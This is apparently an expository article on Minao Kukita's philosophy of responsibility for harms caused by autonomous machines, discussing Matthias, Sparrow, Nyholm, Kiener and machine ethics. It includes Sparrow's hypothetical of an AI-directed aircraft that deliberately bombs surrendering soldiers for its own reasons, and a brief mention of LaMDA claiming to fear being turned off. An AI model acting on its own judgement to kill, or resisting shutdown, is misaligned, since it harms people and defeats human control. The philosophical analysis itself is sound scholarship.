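# Minao Kukita on responsibility for harms caused by autonomous systems

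## Why is it hard to say who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm?

Minao Kukita (久木田水生) is a philosopher of technology and an associate professor in the Graduate School of Informatics at Nagoya University. The university's staff profile, *KUKITA Minao* (updated October 2025), lists a Kyoto doctorate from 2005, early papers on logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and articles on robot ethics from December 2008 onwards. Kukita's main texts on responsibility are two conference papers, *Can or should AI be moral?* (2015) and *Responsibility in the age of autonomous machines* (2016), and *人工知能の倫理* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence", 2017), a report to an advisory council of Japan's communications ministry. Kukita also published a book chapter on autonomous weapons in 2022 and gave a joint talk on automated driving accidents in 2023. In this work, Kukita asks who is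 responsible when an autonomous system injures or kills somebody. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one.

### Blame, liability and the conditions for blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the question can't be answered until they are separated. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on AI, uses the example of a scientist carrying a tube of poison. If a fly gets in the scientist's eye and the tube breaks, the scientist has caused the deaths that follow, but we would not condemn the scientist for them. If the scientist drops the tube on purpose, we would. Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a job, such as the scientist's duty to keep the laboratory safe. The philosophical dispute about autonomous systems is about moral responsibility, which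 means being a fit target of blame or praise. Nobody in the dispute denies that people build these machines or that engineers have duties.

Legal liability means being bound by law to compensate for harm or to be punished for it. It can exist without moral blame. For example, a statute may require a firm to pay for injuries from a faulty product even if the firm took every reasonable care. Even when nobody is legally liable, one can still ask who was morally at fault.

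Most accounts of when it is appropriate to blame someone share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The person must have had some influence over what happened (the control condition), must have known or been able to foresee what might follow (the knowledge condition), and must have been free to act otherwise. The arguments below do not depend on whether engineers or officers have free will, so they mainly concern control and knowledge.

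Computers can make both conditions harder to meet even when they are not autonomous. Judges in several American states have based sentences partly on risk scores from a proprietary algorithm whose workings they did not fully understand. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to the first accident reports all played a part. When many people could have acted differently, it is hard to divide the blame among them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A responsibility gap is a worse problem, because a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, however good the investigation.

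### Matthias: machines that nobody can predict

The name comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre. Matthias begins with existing practice, in which the operator is responsible for what happens while a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual transfers responsibility to the operator because it tells them how the machine will behave and so gives them control over it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn the house down with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

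People are not responsible for what they cannot control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician or anybody else, and society absorbs the loss through means such as taxation and insurance. Matthias therefore accepts occasional accidents for which nobody is to blame. The worry is that learning machines produce a growing class of such cases.

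The paper explains the difficulty by tracing how control passes, in stages, from the designer to the machine and the surroundings it learns from. In conventional software, a programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct it, so every error is the programmer's. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may run in an order its author does not know, though the rules stay readable. A neural network stores what it has learned as a matrix of numerical weights instead of readable rules, and the only way to find out how it will behave is to test it. Reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, continues after the machine enters service, and the designer has to permit mistakes because the system cannot learn without them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. A mobile agent may also act far out of its maker's sight,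 so that the maker learns of a fault too late to intervene.

One of Matthias's own examples is an office building whose lifts learn traffic patterns to cut waiting times. One day a lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The lift had changed its own parameters since installation, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this wait. There may well be a mathematical proof that the algorithm will eventually reach the best overall waiting time, but it would not help anyone foresee what happens to one passenger on one afternoon. Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, but that is different from being responsible for the missed meeting.

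Only money is at stake here. Matthias also describes a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

Having a human expert check the machine's decisions is not always a practical remedy. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have tuned it to avoid missing a cancer, which causes more false alarms, and a false alarm can do serious financial and emotional damage. But if a pathologist were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In other cases, the machine is too fast for a human to supervise, or has information that the supervisor lacks.

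The remaining option is to give up learning machines. Matthias thinks this is unrealistic, because traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for simpler programs that a person could verify, and most citizens would not want to abandon these applications. By this argument, society must either give up learning machines or accept a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility will not close.

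The argument is most open to challenge on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. The maker of a learning lift knows that some passengers will wait too long. Matthias replies that a statistic (97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, say) guarantees nothing about the particular error, and so does not help in assigning responsibility for it. Anyone who thinks that knowingly running a risk is enough for blame will reject that reply, and the Cambridge chapter, for one, denies that autonomous systems must create a responsibility gap at all. The argument is weaker still for legal responsibility. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a legislature can make a manufacturer pay for a harm that the manufacturer could not have foreseen. The argument has its force on the moral question of whether that would be just.

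### Sparrow: a war crime without a criminal

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. At the time, the United States Army had plans for what the press called a robot army. Suppose an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The machine had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or acted to frighten the onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom we should try when a machine does it.

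This matters because, on Sparrow's view, fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. The requirement belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how wars are fought. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided and why. War crimes trials also need defendants. Sparrow allows that accidents happen in war and that nobody will answer for some deaths, but the principle rules out a kind of weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible.

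If the programmers who designed the system were negligent, we can blame them. But they may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and then whoever sends it into battle is responsible for that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, which is part of what it means to call it autonomous. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

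Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the deaths. Sparrow agrees that this may be good enough if "autonomous" only means "not fully predictable". But the new weapons are supposed to choose their own targets and to be more reliable than dumb ones. If the machine really chooses, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the result.

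**The machine.** Holding someone morally responsible means thinking they can properly be blamed or praised, and so punished or rewarded. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we found it was innocent. No weapon then existing or planned came close to meeting that condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to die in place of a soldier.

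Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to be blamed for what they do. Autonomous weapons seem likely to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Sparrow concludes that deploying them would be unethical because it would wrong either the victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or the officer, if held responsible for acts the officer could not control.

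Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval before every shot would help only for a while. Battles are getting faster, radio links are easy to attack, and a force that waits for approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commanding officer. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it may attack surrendering troops seems much like the officer who uses artillery. To distinguish the two cases, Sparrow needs a sense in which the machine *could* choose otherwise that goes beyond unpredictability, and he concedes that this "could" must stay "somewhat mysterious". He also accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and his argument is about more autonomous ones.

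### Two arguments, often run together

Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments depend on different premises, and Sparrow's notes do not cite Matthias, but writers now tend to treat the two as one argument. Robillard (2025), for example, in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, credits Sparrow with popularising the "responsibility gap" argument and ranks it among the most popular arguments of principle against autonomous weapons.

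Matthias's argument requires only that machines be unpredictable and that people lose control of them as a result. It applies to lifts, toys and diagnostic software as well as missiles, including machines that nobody would describe as deciding for themselves. Sparrow says explicitly that unpredictability does not capture what makes weapons autonomous. His argument also requires the claim that, in a just war, someone must be responsible for the deaths. Without that claim, the lack of anyone to hold responsible would be unfortunate but no reason to ban the weapons.

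Matthias and Sparrow therefore reach different conclusions. When a learning lift makes an executive late, the lack of anyone to blame is not in itself an injustice, and insurance can cover the loss. Matthias wants moral practice and legislation to address the gap while the machines stay in use. Insurance is not enough for the surrendering soldiers. On Sparrow's account, they and their families are owed a person who answers for the decision, and if the weapon makes that impossible, it must not be used. An objection to one argument can therefore leave the other intact. For example, showing that just war theory does not require a person to answer for the decision would counter Sparrow's argument but leave Matthias's lift case unresolved.

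### Kukita's place in the debate

Kukita's documented link is to Sparrow, who spoke in September 2014 at a seminar that Nagoya University lists among Kukita's activities, on what we should expect of robots "when they come to kill us". The month before, Kukita gave a talk in Denmark called "Another Case Against Killer Robots". In the abstract, on Aarhus University's *Responsibility and agency* page, Kukita objects that the usual arguments apply only to warfare and do not rule out, say, a robot executioner. Sparrow's argument has the same limit, although the abstract does not name Sparrow. Kukita instead objected to the distance that robots put between those who act and those who suffer the act.

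Kukita's 2015 paper then cites *Killer Robots* for the problem that nobody can be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes. Matthias is not in its reference list. The 2017 report returns to Sparrow's objection, which it says remained central to the debate about drones and autonomous weapons. The report summarises the objection loosely, as an argument about unmanned aircraft. Sparrow's case depends on the weapon choosing its own targets, because a drone flown by a remote pilot leaves someone who can be put on trial.

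Kukita's position in the 2016 paper is known only from the abstract. Kukita observes that ethics has traditionally applied responsibility only to humans and groups of humans, and plans to set out the usual conditions for responsibility, show how autonomous machines create problems for them, and consider how the concept has to change. Matthias took a similar approach in 2004, but the abstract mentions neither Matthias nor Sparrow, and the similarity is not evidence that Kukita was discussing Matthias.

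A year later, in Turin, Kukita gave a talk called "When HAL kills, stop asking who is to blame". HAL is the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the title plays on an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?". Sparrow had cited that essay as the most serious philosophical defence he had seen of the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

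## Does Kukita think a machine can be responsible?

Kukita thinks that machines as they are now cannot be responsible. Kukita states this view most fully in a 2015 conference paper of only two pages, *Can or should AI be moral?*, which examines machine ethics, a research programme that tries to build machines capable of moral judgement. Supporters of the programme start from the same unpredictability that troubled Matthias. They argue that it could lead to disaster, so the machines should be able to respect values such as life and health.

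At the time, most of this research relied on formal logic. Selmer Bringsjord, who had started a project on moral robots with US Navy support the year before, proposed to build on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Michael and Susan Anderson were working on a system that Kukita described in 2017 as learning the rules experts follow in real ethical dilemmas and applying them to new cases. Susan Anderson openly stated the underlying assumption that ethics is, in principle, computable.

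### The argument from who acts

Kukita's main practical objection would stand even if such a machine usually chose the right act. In Kukita's paper it takes up a few sentences, which come to four steps:

1. Moral judgement depends on who acts as well as on what they do. The same act can deserve a different judgement when a different person does it.
2. We cannot morally assess agents who lack the capacity to answer for their acts. Kukita's examples are children and people with dementia.
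3. Acts with serious moral consequences carry responsibility, but when a robot acts, it is unclear who bears it.
4. Having an agent without that capacity do something morally serious is open to criticism as an irresponsible act in its own right.

The argument also needs the premise that robots belong with the children in step 2. Step 3 does not establish this, because "unclear" might only mean that the blame is hard to divide among the people involved. Kukita's remarks about emotion and meaning later in the paper support the premise.

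Step 4 is also too strong. Rescue teams send dogs to search collapsed buildings, and a dog cannot answer for a survivor it misses, but we don't call the team irresponsible, because the handler answers for the search. The criticism therefore applies only where no human answers for the task as the handler does. It is also a criticism of the people who hand the task over, who, like the maker of Matthias's lifts, can be at fault for the handover without being responsible for a particular harm that follows.

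Kukita thinks the worry is most serious for weapons that attack without human intervention, which the United States, Britain and Israel were developing. Soldiers must not attack non-combatants or people who surrender, and American researchers were trying to build robots that would follow such rules in combat. Kukita cites Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) as an example. Such a robot might do the right things, but Kukita uses Sparrow's point about war crimes to show that the question of who does them remains.

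Kukita adopts Sparrow's conclusion in a single sentence, without Sparrow's argument against blaming the programmer or the officer, and so does not defend the conclusion against objections to that argument. But the four steps don't depend on the theory of just war, and they apply equally to a machine that makes grave decisions in a hospital or a prison.

### Moral behaviour without moral understanding

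Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen defend machine ethics in *Moral Machines* (2009), which Kukita later translated into Japanese with Shimpei Okamoto. They distinguish full morality, which involves consciousness and will, from functional morality, which depends only on behaviour. They argue that machines can have only functional morality and that we should be content with that. Allen and two colleagues had proposed a moral Turing test in 2000. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, and the moral version applies this idea to moral questions.

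Kukita rejects functional morality as a substitute for full morality because emotion is essential to being moral, and acknowledges that mainstream ethicists in Europe and America would disagree with this reason. In Kukita's view, being moral depends on understanding what something is worth to another person, caring about them and feeling with them, and manipulating symbols involves none of this. A moral Turing test therefore measures the wrong thing, since a machine could give every answer a caring person would give without caring.

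Kukita also fears that moral practice may lose its authenticity if people accept behaviour that merely looks moral. He draws on the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who criticised robots such as Paro, a seal-shaped therapy robot that behaves as if it cares about its user. Users start to care about the robot, but it does not care about them, and Turkle warned against a culture that settles for such relationships.

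Kukita calls the technical side of the difficulty the "ethical symbol grounding problem", which a 2013 conference paper, *Can robots understand values?*, discusses. The ordinary symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a computer can mean anything when the program only relates them to other symbols. The symbol "apple" can at least be connected to an object, but nothing so definite corresponds to "happiness" or "dignity", which people themselves find hard to grasp. Kukita therefore expects the ethical problem to be far harder. This summary relies on a short account from 2015, the only available evidence of how the 2013 argument went. The lack of an object can't be the whole difficulty, because "debt" and "Tuesday" have none either. Presumably "dignity" is also hard because nobody fully understands it without caring about the people who have it.

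A chatbot conversation from 2022 shows what ungrounded words might look like. In *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, Morioka (2023) discusses a transcript, published by the engineer Blake Lemoine, of exchanges with Google's LaMDA, whose replies included claims to be a person and to fear being turned off. When Lemoine asked what meditation meant to it, the reply was that it sat quietly for a while every day. LaMDA had no body, and Morioka concluded that the program was summarising or quoting something a human had written. Morioka was writing about consciousness, but the example also fits Kukita's point.

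Kukita draws on Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, whose 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* criticised the AI of its day, to explain what would give a machine's moral words meaning. Winograd and Flores treat speaking as a way of taking on commitments. For example, someone who makes a promise must keep it or answer for breaking it. Kukita concludes that a machine would need a complete commitment to society for its moral words to have meaning, which means living with us and sharing a common fate.

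The condition of sharing a fate is the closest Kukita comes to saying what a responsible machine would need. A machine might control its actions and foresee their results better than any person, and so meet the control and knowledge conditions, but still not meet this one. Kukita doesn't explain what sharing a fate involves. A plausible reading is that the machine must be able to lose the kinds of things we can lose, so that its mistakes matter to it as well.

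Another Japanese philosopher, Masayoshi Shibata, requires less of a machine than Kukita does. According to a 2022 survey of the debate by Inohara (猪ノ原次郎), Shibata imagined an agent alone in an empty universe and argued that it would have no duties, because ethics requires other agents with the same rights and duties in the same community. Shibata also used the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of facts that explain why humans need rules, such as that people are easily hurt and resources are limited. Robots may not share these limits, but Shibata would still admit them to the moral community if they showed a minimal everyday understanding of other minds, under rules that people would have to deliberately create.

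Supporters of functional morality can accept much of Kukita's argument, because they wanted to prevent accidents, and a car that brakes for a child does that whether or not it cares about the child. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins suggested in 2019 that researchers should stop talking about artificial moral agents and say "safe robots" instead. Kukita's argument does not rule out safe robots. Kukita objects to treating a machine's output as a moral judgement with authority over people, whether the machine uses a logic-based program, a neural network or data from the web. Kukita warns that giving machines this authority would dramatically change human moral practice, and says people should at least be on their guard.

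Mark Coeckelbergh, whose *AI Ethics* Kukita helped to translate, argues that we respond to how other people look and behave without asking them to prove that they are conscious, and questions why robots should have to meet a higher standard. Kukita did not address this in 2015, but "Wheat and Pepper", an essay completed in 2020 that Morioka included in the same collection, gives a reason to distrust appearances. Kukita describes an experiment in which infants watched a round shape try to climb a slope while a triangle helped it and a square got in its way. Afterwards the infants seemed to prefer the triangle. Kukita calls this readiness to see cooperation in non-human objects a "security hole" in human psychology, which social robots could exploit. If that is right, a robot's caring manner is poor evidence that it cares. Common fate is perhaps easier to check than consciousness, because it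 concerns how a machine lives with others.

### Agents that nobody can blame

Kukita's denial that robots are moral agents goes back at least to March 2009, when *ロボット倫理学の可能性* ("The possibility of robot ethics") appeared in the bulletin of Kyoto University's philosophy department. The evidence for this denial is second-hand and comes from the abstract of a University of Tsukuba thesis, in which Fukuda (福田朗) reports that Kukita also thought robots autonomous enough to make moral judgements were possible in theory but unlikely in practice. The abstract does not give Kukita's reasons. Wallach, by contrast, thought people would inevitably develop such robots.

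Fukuda found that the answer depends on the theory of agency. It is hard to call a robot a moral agent on a Kantian theory, but possible on that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which Wallach supports. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and J. W. Sanders call something accountable if we can identify it as the source of a good or bad result, and responsible if it is also a proper target of moral evaluation. For them, accountability is enough to make something a moral agent. Matthias's robot dog could therefore count as a moral agent when it runs into the child, although nobody could sensibly blame it.

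As Inohara summarises Floridi and Sanders's theory, it does not need robots to be responsible, which reduces its conflict with Kukita's. Fukuda concluded from the case of self-driving cars that neither theory lets us realistically hold a robot responsible. The remaining disagreement is about whether a being that cannot answer for its acts can be a moral agent. Kukita has not answered Floridi and Sanders on this. The 2015 paper does not cite Floridi, and in 2017 Kukita reviewed only Floridi's later book *The 4th Revolution*, which is about how information technology changes people's idea of what it is to be human.

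The textbook *ロボットからの倫理学入門* ("An introduction to ethics from robots", 2017), which Kukita wrote with Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki, devotes a chapter to whether robots can be responsible agents. The science fiction writer Gengen Kusano, who reviewed the book that year, reports that the chapter gives up on ultimate control. Roughly, a person would have ultimate control only if they had also chosen the character and circumstances behind their choices. The chapter instead presents illusionism as promising. This is the view that moral practice needs the idea of responsibility even if responsibility is an illusion. It would follow that lacking ultimate control does not set robots apart from us.

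This cannot be credited to Kukita, because Kusano does not say who wrote which chapter. Sasaki is a more likely author, having published an article on responsibility and control in robot ethics in 2013, though that is only weak evidence. In Inohara's account of that article, Sasaki's position is far from Kukita's. Sasaki drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that responsibility depends on whether the mechanism behind an act responds suitably to reasons. On that view, a responsible act need not involve deliberation or any conscious process, and a robot's mechanism may be easier to assess than a person's.

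Other chapters also fit poorly with the 2015 paper, and their authorship is just as uncertain. According to Kusano's account of the book by Kukita and colleagues, the fifth chapter answers Turkle's criticism by comparing companion robots to stuffed toys, arguing that most users enjoy the make-believe and so nobody is deceiving them. The seventh argues for restricting or banning autonomous weapons because of arms races and changes in what war means, but it finds no reason to think them ethically worse than other weapons, though Sparrow's objection, if accepted, would be one.

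### Punishment and property for robots

Jerry Kaplan, an American computer scientist and entrepreneur, takes a more practical approach in *Humans Need Not Apply*. In Kukita's 2017 summary for the communications ministry's council, Kaplan expects robots to act autonomously and learn how to behave, and argues that they could then bear responsibility as corporations do. If a robot injured someone, its punishment would make its purpose harder to achieve. Kaplan would also let robots own property.

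A court can fine a company because the company has its own money, though nobody supposes that the company feels guilty. Under Kaplan's proposal, a delivery robot with its own funds could likewise compensate a pedestrian it had knocked down. That might settle legal liability, but moral responsibility is a separate question. Kukita could have replied with a 2009 argument by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, which Inohara also summarises. Himma holds that only a being we can punish can be responsible, and that punishment by definition aims to cause an unpleasant mental state, so a machine without mental states cannot be responsible. Sparrow's remarks on punishing robots suggest the same conclusion, as does Kukita's own emphasis on emotion. But Kukita only notes that Kaplan's proposals are quite concrete, and neither accepts nor rejects them.

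Kukita also reports, without comment, an idea from Jai Galliott's *Military Robots* (2015), which replies directly to Sparrow. Galliott proposes a new concept of responsibility, distributed among human and non-human agents, so that a machine could carry part of it. The 2015 paper and the 2017 report directly answer only one of the opposing views, Wallach and Allen's defence of functional morality.

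There is no evidence that Kukita has since changed position. Nagoya University lists an invited talk Kukita gave on 17 March 2025 about the technical and ethical problems of "moral computing", at a meeting on the moral status of AI, organoids and animals. The title of a September 2023 talk is a question about whether the engineering of morality is possible, but neither title shows what Kukita's position is.

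## What responsibility does Kukita leave with designers, users and society?

Kukita thinks people keep important duties, but that the usual idea of responsibility no longer fits the way they act. In the abstract of the 2016 paper *Responsibility in the age of autonomous machines*, Kukita writes that recent information technology has revealed a limitation in the traditional concept of responsibility, and that this concept has to change for a society where people and autonomous machines coexist. How Kukita thought it should change is unknown, but the 2017 report contains a fuller argument.

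### Blame and reduced autonomy

According to Kukita, "mechanical" work used to mean following fixed rules, so that the result was the same whoever did it, but networked AI now gathers data about everything we do and helps each of us with personal choices. Such systems have biases, whether or not anybody intended them. A bias that reflects unfair discrimination is obviously a problem, but Kukita thinks that even an innocent one can threaten people's autonomy. Goethe's Werther says that anyone can know what he knows, but his heart is his alone. Kukita argues that if machines steer people's hearts, they affect something modern societies have valued highly.

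Following the social psychologist Toshiaki Kozakai, who wrote a book whose title means "Responsibility as a Fiction", Kukita argues that our present concept of responsibility assumes an autonomous individual. Machines now influence moral decisions as well as matters of taste, and Kukita thinks it is morally problematic to place heavy responsibility on people who have lost some of their autonomy. Anyone who builds moral values into technology must therefore rethink, at the same time, how we hold people responsible.

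The writers Kukita has in mind include Cass Sunstein, Peter-Paul Verbeek and machine ethics researchers such as Wallach and Allen. Sunstein proposes setting good default options, because nobody can think hard about every choice. Verbeek argues that technology always shapes how people see the world and act in it, so engineers should deliberately design it to encourage good behaviour.

Suppose a car keeps to the speed limit by itself, and after years of relying on it, a driver stops watching the speedometer. One day the car misreads a sign and hits a pedestrian at twice the limit. The usual view is that the driver is at fault, because the driver could have looked at the speedometer and braked. But on Kukita's argument, it would be unfair to blame this driver as heavily as one who chose to speed, because the car's designers wanted drivers to rely on the system and got them to do so.

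The argument is too broad. Parents, friends and advertisers influence everybody, and if influence alone reduced responsibility, hardly anyone would be fully responsible for anything. That may be true, but then people were never autonomous enough to be responsible, and machines have not changed much. Kukita needs a way to distinguish ordinary influence from influence that excuses people, and the 2017 report does not include one.

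The control and knowledge conditions suggest that influence excuses people to the extent that it takes away a real chance to notice a problem or act differently. A judge who sees a risk score can still read the case file, and a harsher sentence is still the judge's decision. If the judge has three minutes for each case and must justify every departure from the score, most of that chance is gone. How people came under the influence also matters. We blame drunk drivers despite their poor control because they chose to drink. Likewise, a hospital director who chooses to rely on a diagnostic program has less of an excuse than a junior doctor who has to use it.

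Kukita's claim concerns *heavy* responsibility, so it supports reducing a user's blame but not removing it. But reducing one person's blame does not increase anyone else's. If the car's designers took every reasonable care, the driver may deserve little blame and the designers none. The result is close to a responsibility gap, but it arises because people lose some control over their own decisions, not over a machine as in Matthias's cases.

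### Why technology is not neutral

People often say that technology is neither good nor bad in itself. Kukita gives the slogan of America's National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", as a clear example. The slogan also implies that all responsibility lies with the person who pulls the trigger.

Kukita thinks the claim is mistaken, partly because science and technology have values of their own. Scientists prize results that are general, repeatable, simple and expressed in numbers, and engineers also prize efficiency, control and a good balance of costs and benefits. Promoting technology spreads these values through society and pushes aside whatever does not fit them, such as one-off events and things nobody can measure.

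Some products also lend themselves to misuse. Narcotics have medical uses, but people are far more likely to abuse them. In "Wheat and Pepper", the essay in Morioka's collection, Kukita gives the example of the AK-47 rifle. Its parts did not have to fit together as exactly as those of other rifles, which made it easier to produce and more reliable in harsh conditions. Armies, terrorists and criminals all over the world used it.

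A defender of neutrality could reply that a rifle has no desires, and that its "bias" is only a fact about how people behave. Kukita can accept this, because a maker can still foresee predictable misuse, which satisfies the knowledge condition. The maker then shares responsibility with the user, who is no less to blame for the shooting.

Kukita concludes that engineers, users and policymakers all have a duty to consider the particular biases of each technology. The 2017 report does not explain how to divide this duty among them or what they owe to anyone harmed. The duty is to look ahead, so whether an engineer has fulfilled it does not depend on whether the product harms anyone.

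It is also hard to know how far ahead designers must look. In "Wheat and Pepper", Kukita doubts whether inventors could have anticipated the long-term results of their work, and compares introducing many autonomous AI devices to releasing unknown species into an ecosystem. Kukita's answer is to consider every conceivable possibility so that society can respond quickly to surprises, but nobody can literally do that. A more workable standard would require designers to investigate likely misuse before releasing a product, then monitor its effects and act on reports of problems. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would then be at fault for ignoring complaints about delays, but not for failing to predict a particular one.

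### Distance from the people harmed

Kukita also objects to how killer robots could change moral judgement. In *Another Case against Killer Robots*, Kukita (2014) argues that the distance they put between people who act and people who suffer will make our system of norms more rigid. Only the abstract of this five-page paper is available, on Aarhus University's conference page. The objection differs from a common complaint about remote weapons, that distance makes killing easier. Kukita assumes that rigid norms are bad because morality is provisional and should stay open to change, a view Kukita attributes in the abstract to the philosophers David Gunkel and Slavoj Žižek.

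Kukita's example of a robot executioner suggests how distance could make norms rigid, which the abstract does not explain. A human executioner has to face the prisoner, and may hesitate, refuse or come to think the punishment is wrong. If enough executioners do, the law may change. If a robot carries out the sentence, the people who passed the law never have to see what it involves. On this reading, most of the responsibility lies with the people who write the rules, and the robot makes it easier for them to ignore that responsibility.

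Some norms should be rigid. Soldiers should never shoot people who surrender, and that rule protects people less if soldiers can make exceptions under pressure. Kukita's argument is therefore more convincing for practices that may themselves be wrong, such as execution, than for the basic protections in the laws of war. At the same conference, Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson defended nearly the opposite position, arguing that autonomous weapons would reduce suffering, increase accountability and leave responsibility with humans.

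### People as supervisors

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also thinks that responsibility stays with humans. Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is a fairly advanced agent, because it pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to a supervisor who can stop it. But it is not a responsible agent, because it cannot understand criticism or defend what it did. More importantly, it does not act alone, since the traveller chooses the destination, and the engineers and lawmakers decide how the car should behave on the way.

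Nyholm compares the car to a small child. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does so properly, they are working together, even though the child does most of the raking. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible, even though the child holds the gun. The example fits Kukita's 2015 view that it is irresponsible to give a morally serious task to an agent that cannot answer for it.

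Nyholm suggests finding the responsible humans by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. The answers differ from case to case. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. Three months later a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer makes sense if the person in the car is supervising it and would take over when necessary.

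That condition is the weak point. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose work Nyholm discusses, argue that accidents in automated cars will be too rare for us to expect passengers to stay alert for them. If they are right, the supervisor has the authority to intervene but little practical ability, and Kukita's argument about reduced autonomy applies. Nyholm's military example has a similar difficulty. A commander who stops using a robot because it performs badly controls future missions, but may have had no control over the attack that killed the wrong people.

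Nyholm's argument is stronger against the claim that unpredictability is enough to create a responsibility gap. If you knowingly use a dangerous device that acts at random, you are responsible for the damage. Nyholm allows that real gaps could appear if people completely lost control of advanced robots, but the paper is about machines that people can still stop or update.

### Too many responsible people

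Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Kiener uses the word in a different sense, in which a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be disrespectful.

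AI increases the number of people who may have to answer for a harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and the testers, regulators and executives may have to as well. In Kiener's view, adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. Society then cannot make everybody answer, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

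The dilemma looks less severe than Kiener suggests, because Kiener also says that people who bear more responsibility have a stronger duty to answer and that it may be right to approach them first. Choosing whom to ask on that basis is hardly arbitrary. A larger problem is that Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom we can blame, and pointing to a blameless lorry driver does not answer that question. Kiener replies that if everyone who owes an explanation gives one, defenders of the responsibility gap must show why we would still need someone to blame. Sparrow could answer that families are entitled to know why someone decided to kill their relatives. If the machine made that decision, its operators can explain only why they sent it.

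Kiener's idea fits Kukita's argument about autonomy. We could blame people less when a machine has shaped their decision but still require them to explain what they did. That would be one way to revise our practice of responsibility, as Kukita asks, though there is no evidence that Kukita had it in mind.

Galliott proposes giving machines a share of responsibility, but Kukita's summary leaves out how large that share would be and how a machine would bear it. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), who share Kukita's doubt about relying on a self-sufficient individual, consider dividing responsibility for a self-driving car among its occupants, owner, engineers and perhaps the car's own system. Including the machine is hard to reconcile with Kukita's view that machines cannot answer for their acts. If a court assigned 30% of the responsibility to a robot, nobody would answer for that 30% unless the humans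 remained fully responsible, and then the robot's share would have no effect.

Distributing responsibility among people and institutions avoids this problem. Kukita's report also describes *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection edited by Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. The editors argue that the debate should cover the state that uses drones and the society that promotes the technology. Kukita reports their view without endorsing it, but it is consistent with the duty Kukita places on policymakers.

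### The Minab school strike

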